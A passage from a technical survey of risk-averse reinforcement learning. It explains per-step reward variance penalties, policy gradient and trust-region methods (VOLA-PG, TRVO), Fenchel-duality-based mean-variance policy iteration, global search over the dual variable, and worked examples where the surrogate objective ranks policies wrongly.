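A process with one state and two actions confirms the result. "Low" gives a reward of 0, "high" gives 2, and the policy picks "high" with probability p. Then J = 2p and Var(R) = 4p(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to p is 4 − 8p. The theorem gives the same derivative, even though the calculation holds J fixed: X(high) − X(low) = (2 − 2p)² − (2p)² = 4 − 8p.

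The cancellation is specific to squared deviations. The median minimises the expected absolute deviation, so a penalty on the expected absolute deviation from the mean would generally leave an extra term in the gradient.

### Estimating the gradient from runs

Suppose the agent completes N runs of T steps each. The natural estimate of J is the discounted average reward:

Ĵ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) × (1/N) Σ γᵗ rₜ, summed over all runs and steps

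The first factor makes the weights of the T steps add up to one. Using Ĵ in the squared deviation causes a bias. If Ĵ comes from separate runs, (r − Ĵ)² exceeds (r − J)² by Var(Ĵ) on average. To avoid this, Bisi takes two estimates, Ĵ₁ and Ĵ₂, and the rewards from three independent sets of runs, and replaces the square with the product (r − Ĵ₁)(r − Ĵ₂). The errors of the two estimates are independent, so the product equals (r − J)² on average.

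If a single set of runs is used for everything, the bias has the opposite sign. The discounted average of (r − Ĵ)² equals the discounted average of r² minus Ĵ², so its expectation is Var(R) − Var(Ĵ), apart from the effect of cutting the runs off at T. For long runs, Var(Ĵ) is (1 − γ)² Var(G)/N, which is at most Var(R)/N by Lemma 1. With a hundred runs, the estimate of the per-step variance is therefore at most 1 percent too low on average.

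Two sets are enough to estimate the gradient if all runs have the same length. ∇Var(R) equals ∇E[R²] − 2J∇J, which contains J only to the first power, so it needs only one independent estimate of J. The surplus Var(Ĵ) is the same at every step and favours no action. Return variance requires the same double sampling. A third set is needed only for an unbiased estimate of X itself.

The simplest algorithm based on the theorem is VOLA-PG, for Volatility-Averse Policy Gradient. It repeats four steps:

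1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of runs.
2. Estimate J from the batch.
3. For each action taken, add up the discounted penalised rewards r − λ(r − Ĵ)² from that step onwards. Multiply the sum by γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ), then add over the steps and average over the runs.
4. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction of the result.

Unlike the 2019 paper by Bisi and colleagues, the thesis collects 3N runs per update and splits them into three sets. The gradient formula printed in the thesis needs a correction because it multiplies the squared deviation, but not the reward, by (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ), whereas the theorem gives both the same weight. Implementing the formula as printed would apply about one hundredth of the intended penalty at γ = 0.99 with long runs.

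Because VOLA-PG relies on sums from single runs, its gradient estimates are noisy. Actor-critic methods replace these sums with a learned value function, which, as *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) explains, reduces the variance of the gradient estimate at the cost of some bias. Bisi describes two ways to learn the value function for the mean-volatility objective. The direct method computes penalised rewards with Ĵ and learns from those. The factored method learns two ordinary value functions, v(s) for the rewards and m(s) for the squared rewards, and combines them afterwards:

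z(s) = (1 + 2λJ) v(s) − λ m(s) − λJ²/(1 − γ)

Here z(s) is the expected discounted sum of penalised rewards from state s. A better estimate of J then changes only how v and m are combined, so neither has to be relearned. Bisi's convergence analysis for the direct method bounds the number of samples needed to get close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but such a point may not be the best policy.

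### From the gradient to TRVO

The gradient gives a direction but not a safe distance, and a step that is too long can make the policy worse. TRVO adapts TRPO to control the size of the step. The derivation starts with an exact comparison of an old policy π and a new policy π′, whose mean rewards are J and J′. If one measures the deviations of the new policy's rewards from the old mean, the result is too large by the squared distance between the means:

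E′[(R − J)²] = Var′(R) + (J′ − J)²

where the primes refer to π′. The new policy's objective is therefore

η(π′) = E′[R − λ(R − J)²] + λ(J′ − J)²

With J held at its old value, the first term is the mean reward of π′ in an ordinary decision process. For such processes, a result of Kakade and Langford (2002) expresses the gain over π in terms of advantages. The advantage Adv(s,a) is Z(s,a) minus the average of Z over the actions π takes in s, so it measures how much better a is than the old policy's usual behaviour. This gives the performance-difference lemma in Bisi's thesis:

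η(π′) − η(π) = Σ d′(s,a) Adv(s,a) + λ(J′ − J)²

where d′ is the new policy's occupancy measure. The squared term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid lower bound on the improvement. In the one-state example with λ = 1, moving from p = ½ to "always high" raises η from 0 to 2. The advantage of "high" accounts for 1 and the squared change in the mean for the other 1. TRVO ignores the squared term, which costs little when updates are small, because the term shrinks with the square of the change in J.

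The sum still depends on d′, and the agent has not yet run the new policy. TRVO therefore uses the states that the old policy visits:

H(π′) = η(π) + Σ d(s) π′(a|s) Adv(s,a)

where d(s) is the old policy's discounted share of time in state s. The approximation is good if the two policies act similarly in every state. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. Let D be the largest KL divergence between π and π′ in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage of any pair. Then

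η(π′) ≥ H(π′) − (2γε/(1 − γ)) D

The ideal version of TRVO chooses the π′ that maximises the right-hand side. If π′ = π, the right-hand side equals η(π), because D and the average advantage of a policy over itself are both zero. The maximum is therefore at least η(π), so no update can lower η.

### What the practical algorithm keeps

This guarantee of monotonic improvement requires exact advantages and maxima over all states and actions, which are not available in large problems. The penalty on D is also severe, with a coefficient of 198ε at γ = 0.99, so an update with an expected advantage of 0.1ε is guaranteed to help only if D is below about 0.0005.

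Practical versions of TRPO drop the penalty and instead cap the average KL divergence over the visited states at a chosen limit. Bisi and colleagues acknowledge that this formally gives up the guarantee. H and η still have the same gradient at the old policy, so a short enough step along that gradient raises η, but the theory no longer determines how short the step must be. Support for the practical algorithm therefore has to come from experiments, which have been run on trading and simulated robots. As an alternative, an appendix to the same paper derives safe step sizes for plain gradient ascent.

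Even the ideal guarantee applies only to the mean-volatility objective. The mean-variance objective can still fall in an update that raises its lower bound.

### A reward that depends on the policy

Maximising η resembles an ordinary decision problem with the penalised reward r − λ(r − J)², except that this reward contains the policy's own mean reward J. In an ordinary problem, the reward for each state-action pair is fixed before anyone chooses a policy. Zhang and colleagues call the dependence on J the "policy-dependent-reward issue".

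Dynamic programming and Q-learning assume that the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there on. Penalising per-step reward variance violates this assumption. Suppose a fair coin assigns the agent permanently to one of two branches. The first gives a constant reward c at every step. In the second, the agent chooses between a constant reward of 1 and one of 2. With λ = 1, the objective η is the mean per-step reward minus its variance. If c = 0, choosing 1 gives η = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and choosing 2 gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent should take the smaller reward. If c = 2, choosing 1 gives 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and choosing 2 gives 2, so it should take the larger one. The right choice in the second branch therefore depends on the reward in the first, even though an agent in the second branch can never reach the first.

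More than one policy can also be optimal for the penalised reward it induces. In the one-state example with λ = 1, "high" has the larger penalised reward exactly when J is above ½, that is, when the policy picks "high" with probability p above ¼. "Always low" and "always high" are therefore each optimal for their own penalised reward, although η is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. The gradient theorem does not rule this out, because it describes only small changes to the policy. Gradient ascent that starts with p below ¼ moves towards "always low", the worse of the two.

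Because the reward changes with the policy, VOLA-PG and TRVO run the current policy before each update to re-estimate J. This makes them on-policy methods, which discard their data after an update. Methods that learn from stored data would have to recompute the penalty as the policy changes. This requires the new policy's J, which runs of older policies do not measure directly. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using Fenchel duality to replace J with a separate variable. This gives a sequence of ordinary reinforcement learning problems, each with a fixed reward.

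## Fenchel duality turns the problem into a sequence of standard ones

Expanding the variance in the mean-volatility objective isolates the term that causes the trouble:

η(π) = E[R] − λ E[R²] + λ (E[R])²

The first two terms are expected values of fixed functions of the reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The third is the square of an expected value, which makes the penalised reward depend on the policy. Fenchel duality replaces this square with an expression that is linear in E[R] and introduces one extra variable, y.

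### A square written as a maximum

For any number x,

x² = max over y of (2xy − y²)

x² exceeds 2xy − y² by (x − y)², which is never negative and is zero at y = x, so x² is the maximum of 2xy − y² over y. When x = 3, the expression 2xy − y² equals 5 at y = 1, 8 at y = 2, 9 at y = 3 and 8 at y = 4. For a fixed y, 2xy − y² is the line tangent to the parabola x² at x = y. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents and touches one at each point, so the parabola is the maximum of its tangents.

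Nachum and Dai (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* that the same construction works for other convex functions. The Fenchel conjugate of a function f is f\*(y) = max over x of (xy − f(x)), and for well-behaved convex functions, taking the conjugate twice returns f. Since ½x² is its own conjugate, ½x² = max over y of (xy − ½y²), and doubling both sides gives the identity above.

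Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, applied the identity to return variance. Completing the square in the mean-variance objective gives

E[G] − β Var(G) = β [(E[G] + 1/(2β))² − E[G²]] − 1/(4β)

With x = E[G] + 1/(2β), the task is to maximise 2y(E[G] + 1/(2β)) − y² − E[G²] over the policy and y together. This expression contains no product of two expectations, so for a given y a single episode is enough to estimate its gradient. After each episode, Liu and colleagues' algorithm moves y a small step in the direction 2G + 1/β − 2y. It then moves the policy's parameters in the direction (2yG − G²)S, where S is again the sum of the log-probability gradients over the episode. The policy step has a bias proportional to the step size for y, because the same episode has just changed y, although Liu and colleagues describe the step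 as unbiased.

The duality does not remove E[G²], however. Fixing y gives an ordinary decision problem in the original states when the penalty is on per-step reward variance, but not when it is on return variance, because the squared return is not a sum of single-step rewards. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work in reinforcement learning used Fenchel duality only to address double sampling, whereas they use it to stop the reward from depending on the policy.

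### The modified reward

Applying the identity with x = E[R] gives

η(π) = E[R] − λ E[R²] + λ (E[R])²

= E[R] − λ E[R²] + λ max over y of (2y E[R] − y²)

= max over y of (E[R] − λ E[R²] + 2λy E[R] − λy²)

= max over y of (E[R − λR² + 2λRy] − λy²)

The third line moves everything inside the maximum, which is allowed because λ is nonnegative and the first two terms do not contain y. The fourth line combines the three expectations, since all three are averages over the same occupancy measure. Let F(π,y) be the expression inside the last maximum. Maximising η over policies is then the same as maximising F over policies and y together.

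If y is fixed, −λy² is a constant, and the best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

r̂ = r − λr² + 2λry

This is the modified reward. It does not depend on the policy, so finding the best policy for a given y is an ordinary decision problem with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as the original process.

Subtracting the constant λy² from r̂ gives r − λ(r − y)², which is the penalised reward from before with y in place of the mean J. The dual variable is thus a guess at the policy's mean per-step reward, and a wrong guess lowers the objective by

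η(π) − F(π,y) = λ (E[R] − y)²

This difference is the duality gap. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, derive the same relation without Fenchel duality. They call y the "pseudo mean" and E[(R − y)²] the "pseudo variance", and show that the pseudo variance exceeds the true variance by (E[R] − y)². They compare this with conditional value at risk, which can also be written as an optimum over an auxiliary variable.

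Bisi and colleagues describe the squared term λ(J′ − J)² as a bonus that the new policy receives whether its expected return is higher or lower than the old policy's. They drop it from TRVO because it is difficult to handle. This term is the duality gap of the new policy when y is the old policy's mean J, so TRVO and the Fenchel approach use the same lower bound on η, though TRVO also limits how far the policy may move. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues regard TRVO as a special case of their method. They add that it is unclear whether TRVO's original derivation extends to deterministic policies or to learning from stored data.

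### Mean-variance policy iteration

Mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) starts from some policy π₀ and alternates between two steps:

1. Set yₖ₊₁ to the mean per-step reward of the current policy πₖ.
2. Choose πₖ₊₁ to maximise the expected modified reward with y = yₖ₊₁.

Each step maximises F over one of its two arguments while the other stays fixed, which is called block coordinate ascent. The first step is exact because F is a downward parabola in y with its peak at the policy's mean reward. MVPI takes its name from policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. MVPI's evaluation step computes only one number, while policy iteration computes a value for every state. Its improvement step is a full decision problem with a new reward each time, which any standard algorithm can solve, including policy iteration.

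No round of MVPI can lower the mean-volatility objective. The proof is a chain of three comparisons:

η(πₖ₊₁) ≥ F(πₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁) ≥ F(πₖ, yₖ₊₁) = η(πₖ)

The first inequality holds because η is the maximum of F over y. The second holds because πₖ₊₁ maximises F when y = yₖ₊₁. The final equality holds because yₖ₊₁ is the mean reward of πₖ, where the duality gap is zero. The second inequality only requires πₖ₊₁ to be at least as good as πₖ for the modified reward, so a partial solution of the decision problem is enough if it meets this condition.

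Including the duality gap in the first comparison gives a stronger result:

η(πₖ₊₁) − η(πₖ) ≥ λ (yₖ₊₂ − yₖ₊₁)²

So η strictly increases whenever y changes. With finitely many states and actions, the second step can always return a deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many of those. If both steps are exact, y therefore stops changing after finitely many rounds.

For policies with continuous parameters, such as neural networks, Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker result. Under conditions on the smoothness of the policy and on the set of parameters, the values η(πₖ) converge and the gradient of η approaches zero along some subsequence of the rounds, which guarantees only a stationary point. The proof also assumes that the second step finds the best parameters for each y, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

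### Random rewards, long-run averages and stored data

The derivation uses only the mean of R and the mean of R², so it also holds for random rewards, provided that R is the reward actually received, as in Lemma 1. If the reward for a pair has mean r̄ and variance σ², the expected modified reward is

r̄ − λr̄² − λσ² + 2λr̄y

An algorithm automatically includes the penalty λσ² if it computes r̂ from each observed reward, but omits it if it first averages the rewards for each pair, or predicts them with a learned model, and then squares the result.

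The long-run average version only requires replacing the discounted occupancy measure d with the long-run shares d̄. The objective becomes the average reward minus λ times Filar and colleagues' measure Λ(π), and the modified reward stays the same. Zhang and colleagues state this version for processes in which every policy has a well-defined stationary distribution. They note that it is unclear how to adapt the performance bound behind TRVO to average rewards. The penalty coefficient in that bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

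A fixed reward helps most in off-policy learning, where an agent learns from data collected by other policies or its own earlier versions. Return variance is harder to use here because each run's squared return has to be weighted by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's for the whole sequence of actions. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely to take each of 100 actions, this weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With the modified reward, a program can store single transitions with their original rewards, recompute r̂ whenever y changes, and train on them with any off-policy algorithm.

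Setting y still requires an estimate of the current policy's mean reward. Zhang and colleagues combine MVPI with TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and set y to the average of the 10,000 most recent rewards. Using this average assumes that the policy changes slowly. It also ignores discounting, although the occupancy measure gives later rewards less weight. Their algorithm makes only one TD3 update on a small batch of transitions before it changes y again, so the proof of monotonic improvement does not apply. The evidence for this version comes from its results in simulated control tasks.

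When the agent cannot collect new data, it has no recent rewards. Zhang and colleagues instead learn the ratio between the target policy's occupancy measure and the data distribution, and use it to weight the stored rewards. They leave scaling this reliably to harder tasks for other work.

Islam, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularization*, also learn from a fixed dataset with a reward augmented by a dual variable. Their purpose is different: they penalise variance to prevent the agent from overestimating actions that the data cover poorly. Their derivation should not be copied as printed. It writes the variance as a maximum over the dual variable, but the squared mean enters the variance with a minus sign, so the correct form is a minimum:

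Var(R) = min over y of E[(R − y)²]

As a result, Islam and colleagues subtract the product of the reward and the dual variable in their augmented reward, but the identity requires adding it.

### Larger rewards can be worth less

The modified reward is a downward parabola in r. Its derivative is 1 − 2λr + 2λy, which is zero at

r = y + 1/(2λ)

The penalised value r − λ(r − y)² rises with the reward r up to this point and falls beyond it. With y = 1 and λ = 0.5, the peak is at r = 2. Rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have penalised values of −0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and −0.5, so a reward of 4 is worth the same as a reward of 0.

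The parabola is symmetric about its peak, so a reward of y + 1/λ has the same value as a reward of y, the current mean. Any larger reward counts for less than a reward equal to the mean. At λ = 10, this applies to rewards more than 0.1 above the mean. Because variance penalises deviations in both directions, an agent may therefore turn down an unusually high reward that it could get without giving anything up.

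The peak moves up as y increases, so the same reward can be too large in one round of MVPI and desirable in a later one. Suppose a process has one state and five actions with constant rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and let λ = 2, so that the peak is 0.25 above y. Starting from the action with reward 0, MVPI first moves to the one with reward 0.25. This raises y to 0.25 and the peak to 0.5. After four rounds, MVPI reaches the best policy, which takes the action with reward 1.

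### Where the iteration gets stuck

If the only available actions pay 0 and 1, and MVPI starts with the action that pays 0, it keeps choosing that action. With λ = 2, the modified reward is 0 for the action that pays 0 and 1 − 2 + 4y = 4y − 1 for the action that pays 1. Since y starts at 0, the action that pays 1 has a modified reward of −1. MVPI therefore chooses the action that pays 0 again, and y stays at 0.

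Both constant policies have zero variance, so the second, with η = 1, is better than the first, with η = 0. MVPI does not switch to it, because it compares the new reward of 1 with the old mean of 0 and treats the difference as variance. The duality gap of the second policy at y = 0 is 2(1 − 0)² = 2, which is the difference between its true objective of 1 and the value of −1 that MVPI assigns to it.

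MVPI switches only if y exceeds ¼. The values of F for the two policies show why:

| y | F for "always 0" | F for "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ¼ | −⅛ | −⅛ |
| ½ | −½ | ½ |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

The larger of the two values in each row falls from 0 to −⅛ and then rises to 1, so the best achievable value has two peaks as y varies. MVPI converges to the one on whose side it starts. If the initial policy picks the second action with probability p, then y = p, and MVPI reaches the higher peak only if p is above ¼. Gradient ascent has the same threshold, as the earlier one-state example showed; that example differs from this one only in scale. MVPI can therefore end at a local optimum even when it solves each decision problem exactly.

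Starting with a high value of y does not always help either. Suppose one action always pays 0 and another pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and let λ = 1. The gamble has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so η is −2 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. If MVPI starts from the risk-neutral policy, which takes the gamble, y is 2. A reward of 0 then stays 0, and a reward of 4 becomes 4 − 16 + 16 = 4. The gamble is worth 2 on average and the safe action 0, so MVPI keeps the gamble. A designer who trains a risk-neutral agent first and adds the penalty afterwards can run into this problem.

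Fenchel duality therefore reduces the problem to a standard one for each fixed y, but the joint problem over policies and y can still have several local optima. So a standard algorithm that is guaranteed to solve the problem for each fixed y may not solve the joint problem.

### Finding the global optimum

The objective η is convex in the occupancy measure d, which explains both why local optima occur and how to get past them. It is convex because E[R] and E[R²] are linear in d and λ(E[R])² is convex. If there are finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, defined by linear equations that balance the flow into and out of each state. Each corner of the polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy. A convex function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

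Xia and Ma give a shorter argument for the long-run average version. They fix y at its value in an optimal solution, which leaves an ordinary decision problem, and such a problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

Maximising a convex function is usually hard because many corners can be local maxima. But here all of the curvature comes from a single number, E[R], so it is enough to search over that number. Let B(y) be the largest value of F(π,y) over all policies, found by solving the decision problem for that y. The maximum of B equals the maximum of η, and it occurs where y equals the mean reward of an optimal policy, which lies between the smallest and largest possible rewards.

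A simple method is to solve the problem for evenly spaced values of y. Let π\* be an optimal policy with mean y\*, and let the spacing be δ. Some grid point y′ is at most δ/2 away from y\*. If π′ is the best policy for y′, then

η(π′) ≥ F(π′,y′) ≥ F(π\*,y′) = η(π\*) − λ(y\* − y′)² ≥ η(π\*) − λδ²/4

The best policy found on the grid therefore loses at most λδ²/4. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 2, eight decision problems are enough to bring the loss below 0.01, and 71 are enough for 0.0001. These losses are per step, so at γ = 0.99 a loss of 0.01 corresponds to 1 unit of return. If the algorithm solves each decision problem only approximately, the error adds to the bound, and for neural networks the size of that error is unknown.

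Raising y increases every policy's score in proportion to its mean reward, so the mean reward of the best policy for a given y never falls as y rises. With exact steps, MVPI therefore only moves y in one direction. A run that starts with y at the smallest possible reward ends at or below y\*, and a run that starts at the largest ends at or above it. If the two runs end at the same y, they have found the global optimum. Otherwise, only the values between their endpoints need searching.

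The second observation allows one solution to rule out many policies. By the gap formula, every policy π satisfies

η(π) ≤ B(y) + λ (E[R] − y)²

and the best policy for y satisfies this with equality. No policy whose mean is at least as close to y can therefore beat it. In the example with constant rewards of 0 and 1, solving the problem for y = ½ gives "always 1", whose mean is ½ away from y. All other policies have means between 0 and 1, which are no further away. A single decision problem thus proves that "always 1" is optimal. In the gambling example, y = 1 does the same for the safe action.

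Xia and Ma use this kind of elimination in an algorithm for the long-run average problem. The algorithm repeatedly removes sets of policies dominated by the solution for some y, and they prove that it reaches the global optimum after finitely many iterations. They also show that the range of y divides into finitely many intervals and that one policy is optimal throughout each. For a given policy and y, linear programming gives the interval's end points directly. In the example with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy changes only at y = ¼.

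Xia and Ma say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to compute globally optimal policies for this problem efficiently. They criticise the methods of Bisi, Zhang and their colleagues for converging slowly and getting trapped in local optima. Xia and Ma's method needs a finite process with known transition probabilities, in which every policy leads to a single recurrent class of states. For discounted problems, the equivalent restarting process always meets the last condition.

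A designer who wants to see the whole trade-off between mean and variance does not need y. Cacciamani and colleagues note that, for a fixed horizon, solving ordinary problems with the reward r − κr² for different values of κ should produce all the policies on the best trade-off curve. This reward is the modified reward r̂ divided by 1 + 2λy, with κ = λ/(1 + 2λy), and dividing by a positive number does not change which policy is best.

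The division fails if y is below −1/(2λ), which can happen when rewards are negative. Suppose one action always pays −3 and another pays −1 or −3 with equal probability. At λ = 2, the constant reward is better, with η = −3 against −4, but the other action has the higher expected r − κr² for every positive κ. Adding 3 to all rewards solves the problem, since it raises every policy's mean by the same amount and leaves the variances unchanged. The constant reward then has the higher expected r − κr² for κ above ½.

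*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* uses a pseudo mean for decisions over a fixed number of periods, and proves global convergence for portfolio problems with a special reward function and linear transitions. In one example, the algorithm reaches the optimum at about 10.1 whether it starts from a pseudo mean of 2, 5, 10, 12 or 20. This guarantee does not extend to general processes, so running MVPI from several values of y is worthwhile even if a full grid would take too much computation.

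### One target per time step

The inhomogeneous reward volatility ς², which measures each reward against the mean mₜ for its own time step, allows a similar reformulation. The mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared deviation, so replacing each mₜ by a free target cₜ gives

E[G] − λς² = max over c₀, c₁, … of E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − λ(rₜ − cₜ)²)]

Cacciamani and colleagues use this to exchange the order of the two maximisations, over policies and over targets. For fixed targets, finding the best policy is a standard reinforcement learning problem as long as the state includes the time. An outer search then looks for the best targets. The policy found for one set of targets is a good starting point for the next, which saves computation.

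Alternating between setting each cₜ to the current mean for its time step and solving for the policy still gives monotonic improvement, by the same proof. The method can also still converge to a local optimum, and a global search is much harder here. The duality gap is now a weighted sum of (mₜ − cₜ)² over all time steps, so the search has one dimension per step. If an episode can last 35 steps, a grid with eight values for each target has about 4 × 10³¹ points.

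Cacciamani and colleagues therefore use the nested search only for simple problems with a finite horizon. If the rewards are differentiable functions of the actions, gradient ascent can also adjust the policy and the targets together. For more complex problems, they propose Inhomogeneous Volatility Optimization (IVO), a generalisation of TRVO. IVO estimates each mₜ as the average reward at time t over the runs that have not yet ended, and uses a policy gradient in which the derivatives of the targets drop out.

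The gradient result also holds for other differentiable penalties, provided that each target is the unique value that minimises the expected penalty. One such penalty is quadratic until the reward exceeds its target by 1/(2λ), then grows linearly. Beyond that point, the reward minus this penalty stays constant, whereas with the quadratic penalty it falls.

Exact optimisation of these objectives can make an agent delay reaching its goal. Cacciamani and colleagues show this on a small grid by searching over the targets and solving each inner problem exactly. The agent receives −1 per step, 35 for reaching a goal and −35 for hitting an obstacle, and a random move replaces its chosen one 8 percent of the time. With the quadratic penalty and moderate risk aversion, the agent takes the risky short route and could reach the goal at the fourth step, but it makes two unnecessary moves and arrives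 at the sixth.

Their probable explanation is that random moves delay many runs, so the target for the fourth step is low and a reward of 35 then incurs a large penalty. By the sixth step, most runs can reach the goal, so the target can be high. The penalty that becomes linear does not remove the detours. IVO with neural networks has difficulty finding such small improvements near the goal, and Cacciamani and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods may give more reasonable policies in practice for this reason.

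## Constructed examples in which the surrogate ranks policies wrongly

Even a learner that finds the global optimum of the mean-volatility objective can choose the wrong policy, because that objective may rank policies differently from the mean-variance objective. Small examples with exact numbers prove that such misrankings are possible and show how they arise, but do not show how common they are in real tasks.

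### The condition for a misranking

Let policies A and B have the same mean reward, and let A have the lower return variance. The mean-variance objective then prefers A for every positive β. The mean-volatility objective prefers B for every positive λ if Var(R) is higher under A. By the exact gap, Var(R) = (1 − γ)² Var(G) + E[W], where W is the variance of the rewards over time within a run. The surrogate therefore misranks the two policies when

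E[W_A] − E[W_B] > (1 − γ)² (Var(G_B) − Var(G_A)) > 0

The condition means that A's rewards vary more within a run, by a margin larger than the difference in return variance multiplied by (1 − γ)². Neither λ nor β appears in the condition, so tuning the coefficient cannot correct the error. The factor (1 − γ)² is 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, any difference in within-run variance above 0.01 therefore outweighs a difference of 100 in return variance.

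If the two sides of the first inequality are equal, the surrogate ranks the two policies equally, as it does "always stay" and "always switch" in the High and Low process. A tiny change in the rewards then decides the ranking. Suppose "switch" gives a reward of 2.01 in High and −0.01 in Low, while "stay" still gives 2 and 0. Var(R) is then 1.02 under "switch" and 1 under "stay", so the surrogate ranks "stay" higher, even though the return variance is 4 under "stay" and only 0.45 under "switch".

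For policies with different means, the condition does depend on the coefficients. With λ = β/(1 − γ), the mean-variance objective M exceeds the rescaled surrogate by β E[W]/(1 − γ)². The surrogate then prefers B to a better policy A when

0 < M(A) − M(B) < β (E[W_A] − E[W_B])/(1 − γ)²

### A certain total against a gamble

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent chooses between two policies in a fixed starting state. Under policy A, the rewards alternate between 1.9 and 0 with certainty, starting with 1.9. Under policy B, a fair coin sets the first reward to 0.5 or 1.5, and that reward then repeats forever.

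The steps on which A's reward is 1.9 have a total weight of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 1/1.9, so A's mean reward is 1, the same as B's. A's mean squared reward is 1.9²/1.9 = 1.9, so its Var(R) = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9. B's rewards are always 0.5 away from the mean, so its Var(R) = 0.25.

| Policy | Return | Var(G) | (1 − γ)² Var(G) | E[W] | Var(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
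| B | 5 or 15 | 25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The surrogate ranks the gamble above the certain total, whatever the value of λ. It can do so even when the gamble has a lower return in every run. Suppose B's reward is 0.6 lower at each step, so that its return is −1 or 9, while A's is always 10. With λ = 1, the mean-volatility objective is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for this version of B and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for A.

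For λ above 10/9, the surrogate also ranks earning 0 at every step above policy A, although A's reward is never negative. This error cannot occur under the mean-variance objective, which always ranks the larger of two certain returns higher.

An example by Bonetti resembles this one, but the wrong ranking there comes from subtracting any variance, whether of returns or of single rewards. A gardening agent moves across a grid towards a goal, either fast or slowly, with a greater risk of losing its direction at high speed. It can also quit at once by stepping onto the grass, where it may hit people, and for this it always receives the lowest possible reward. At high levels of risk aversion, the mean-volatility objective ranks quitting first, because the reward then varies little. With a large enough β, the mean-variance objective also ranks a certain loss above an uncertain gain, because the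 certain loss has no return variance.

Bonetti's remedy is to apply other risk measures to the per-step reward. Conditional value at risk never ranks quitting as the best policy, and a penalty on the mean absolute deviation does so only if its coefficient exceeds ½. However, both measures still rank B above A, although they rank A above B when applied to the return. The mean of the worst tenth of per-step rewards is 0 under A and 0.5 under B, and the mean absolute deviation is 0.95 under A and 0.5 under B. Like per-step variance, both measures pool the rewards of all runs, so they don't depend on which rewards came from the same run.

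### Penalties on planned differences

Bisi and colleagues use a deterministic process to show how their measure, per-step reward variance, differs from return variance. The agent chooses between actions a and b. Both have a return variance of 0, but the per-step reward variance is 1/γ for a and 100/γ for b. For example, rewards that alternate between 1 and −1/γ have a variance of 1/γ, and rewards ten times as large have a variance of 100/γ. In both cases each pair of rewards cancels after discounting, so the return is 0.

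The mean-variance objective scores such policies equally, while the surrogate ranks a higher. Bisi and colleagues also consider a version in which a small quantity ε breaks the tie. A mean-variance agent then always chooses b, but a mean-volatility agent may choose a. With the alternating rewards above and γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 to each positive reward of b raises its mean per-step reward by about 0.05. Its per-step reward variance exceeds a's by about 111, so the surrogate ranks a higher for any λ above about 0.0005.

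In the two-step Gaussian example of Cacciamani and colleagues, minimising the surrogate even adds randomness that the agent could avoid without lowering its return. The total reward is always 1, and the agent's choice a₀ sets both the mean and the standard deviation of the first reward. At a₀ = 0 the rewards are 0 and 1 with certainty, and Var(R) is ¼. At a₀ = ½ both rewards have a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of ½, and Var(R) is again ¼. The surrogate therefore penalises the certain rewards as heavily as the random ones, and it is smallest at a₀ = ¼, where Var(R) is ⅛.

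The randomness does not affect the total here, because the second reward cancels it. If the second reward is instead the fixed number 1 − a₀, the randomness remains, and the total has mean 1 and standard deviation |a₀|. A mean-variance agent then picks a₀ = 0. But Var(R) is now a₀²/2 + (a₀ − ½)², which is smallest at a₀ = ⅓. Minimising the surrogate therefore gives the total a standard deviation of ⅓ in exchange for bringing the expected rewards closer together, at ⅓ and ⅔ instead of 0 and 1.

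Measuring each reward against the mean for its own time step, as Cacciamani and colleagues propose, corrects both versions of the Gaussian example as well as the ranking of A and B. It does not correct errors that come from the timing of noise. Suppose every reward has a mean of 1, and some rewards also contain independent noise with variance 1. Under the policy "early", only the first reward is noisy. Under the policy "late", every reward from the 21st onwards is noisy. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

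| Policy | Var(R) | Var(G) |
|---|---|---|
| early | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| late | 0.122 | 0.078 |

The surrogate prefers "early", although its return variance is 13 times that of "late". Noise at time t has a weight proportional to γᵗ in Var(R) but γ²ᵗ in Var(G), because the return multiplies the noise by γᵗ and taking the variance squares that factor. Var(R) therefore gives late noise too much weight relative to Var(G). Using a separate mean for each time step doesn't change this result, since all the means are equal.

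### Harmless changes to the reward that alter the ranking

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward at time t, and every run reaches that step. The return of every run then changes by γᵗc. This leaves the return variance of every policy as it was and changes all expected returns by the same amount, so the mean-variance ranking stays the same. Per-step reward variance, however, changes by

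2cw (mₜ − E[R]) + c²w(1 − w), with w = (1 − γ)γᵗ

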